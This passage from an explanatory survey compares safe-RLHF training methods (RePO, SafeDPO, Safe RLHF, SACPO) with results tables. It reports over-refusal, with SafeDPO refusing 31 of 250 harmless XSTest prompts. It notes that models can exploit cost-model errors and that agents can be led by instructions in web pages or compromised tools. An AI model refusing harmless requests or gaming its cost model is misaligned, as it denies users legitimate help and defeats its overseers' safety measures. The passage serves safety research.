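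Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0). Safe answers then have a cost of zero, however safe they are, and can't offset harmful ones, so a zero budget again rules out every violation. RePO trains on safe answers to improve only helpfulness, and on unsafe ones to improve both helpfulness and safety. As with any zero budget, the weight on the cost can rise but never fall, so RePO caps it.

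RePO was compared with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. The cost model from Safe RLHF's first round was used to train the RePO models. It also produced the average costs and the first set of safety rates in the table. GPT-4 produced the second set of safety rates, mostly on different prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
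|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.3 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | none | – | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.1 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

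The Llama results are the fairer comparison, because Peng and colleagues trained all three methods themselves, whereas for Alpaca they used published versions of the other two. Safe RLHF brought the average cost on Llama well below zero, but the cost model still rated 23% of its answers unsafe. RePO reduced this to 9%, and its answers were slightly more helpful than the starting model's. However, GPT-4 judged 31% of RePO's answers unsafe. A limit on the cost of every answer can only exclude harms that the cost model detects, and a language model may also learn to exploit the cost model's errors, as an agent can with any learned cost.

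*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the limit on average cost but adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model probably meets it. The guarantee protects against sampling error in the estimated average, but not against safety compensation.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead compares the distribution of costs before and after training. The trained model should exceed any given cost no more often than the original model did. For example, if 10% of the original model's answers have a cost above 5, at most 10% of the trained model's answers may. This prevents the worst answers from becoming more common. However, more than half of Alpaca-7B's answers were harmful before training, and this requirement alone would allow the same share afterward.

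### Labels without a cost model

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model, which *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes takes a lot of memory and computing power. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains only the language model. For each recorded pair of answers, it makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely than they were under the original model. PreSa's score for robot segments also uses the ratio of new to old probabilities.

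*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds safety labels by editing pairs of answers in which the more helpful one is initially preferred.

| More helpful answer | Other answer | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe or unsafe | keeps the pair |
| unsafe | safe | swaps the two, so the safe answer is preferred |
| unsafe | unsafe | discards the pair |

SafeDPO then trains on the edited pairs using ordinary DPO. It needs no comparisons of harm, so each pair requires three judgements instead of four. The 27,000 training pairs therefore require about 81,000 judgements.

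Kim and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this has the same ideal solution as forbidding every unsafe answer. The ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \ \text{ if } y \text{ is safe, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where π_ref is the original model, r is helpfulness and β determines how strongly the new model stays close to the original. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 50% of the time, a safe explanation 30% and a refusal 20%, and the explanation is helpful enough to double its weight relative to the refusal. The harmful answer's probability drops to zero. The other two have weights of 0.6 and 0.2, so the new model gives the explanation 75% of the time and refuses 25% of the time.

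The method also has an optional margin Δ, which strengthens training on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. At the start of training, the new and original models are identical, so the gradient from such a pair has a weight of σ(0) = 0.5 without the margin and σ(2) ≈ 0.88 with Δ = 2. The margin does not change the ideal solution, but Δ = 50 made the model less helpful. *BSO* (2026), which presents another direct method based on safety labels, describes the margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the original objective.

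In a human evaluation with 200 answers per method, SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and Safe RLHF scored 0.932, a difference of about two answers. Their helpfulness scores were also nearly equal, 0.499 and 0.497. The model before safety training scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. Many of the test questions ask for something harmful, so evaluators often rate safe answers as unhelpful.

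These scores don't show whether a model also refuses harmless requests. Kim and colleagues tested this on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Some of the safe prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the answers. "DPO, filtered" trains only on pairs in which the more helpful answer is safe.

| Method | Full or partial refusals of safe prompts | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
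|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, filtered | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to the 200 unsafe prompts, while Safe RLHF gave 31. But SafeDPO at least partly refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, while Safe RLHF refused only eight. The filtered version shows that discarding every pair with an unsafe preferred answer isn't enough. If the other answer in such a pair is safe, SafeDPO instead swaps the two, so the model also learns to prefer a safe answer over a more helpful but harmful one.

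The more direct cause of the extra refusals is probably that the network generalises from unsafe answers to harmless ones with similar wording. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict constraint, but the ideal policy keeps every safe answer available, so strictness alone would not make the model refuse a question about a video game.

Because SafeDPO discards pairs with two unsafe answers, it learns nothing from a prompt whose recorded answers are all harmful unless someone adds a safe one. Refusals are the easiest safe answers to write, but adding many of them could make the model refuse more often. Safe RLHF can still use pairs of unsafe answers to learn which is worse, and it scores new answers during training. Training with its cost model can also reward a small improvement, such as a drop in cost from 8 to 3, before the language model has produced a safe answer.

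*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also avoids retraining the language model by applying the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

### Images and tools

The original method covered only single answers to written prompts. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that also take images as input. It still uses separate reward and cost models and alternates between updating the language model and the multiplier.

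Agents that use tools differ more because they may do harm through an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, while their text remains polite. The instruction to do so may also come from a web page or a compromised tool instead of the user. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, therefore classify both user prompts and tool outputs as benign, malicious or sensitive. They train the agent in a sandbox that simulates the tools, with a reward shaped to encourage safe decisions. They report that the agent resisted attacks much better and remained useful on benign tasks.

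As in Safety Gym, code can compute some of the costs in the sandbox. It can check whether the agent deleted a file or sent a password to a stranger, and return a cost at the step where it happened. A person may still have to judge whether the user wanted that file deleted.
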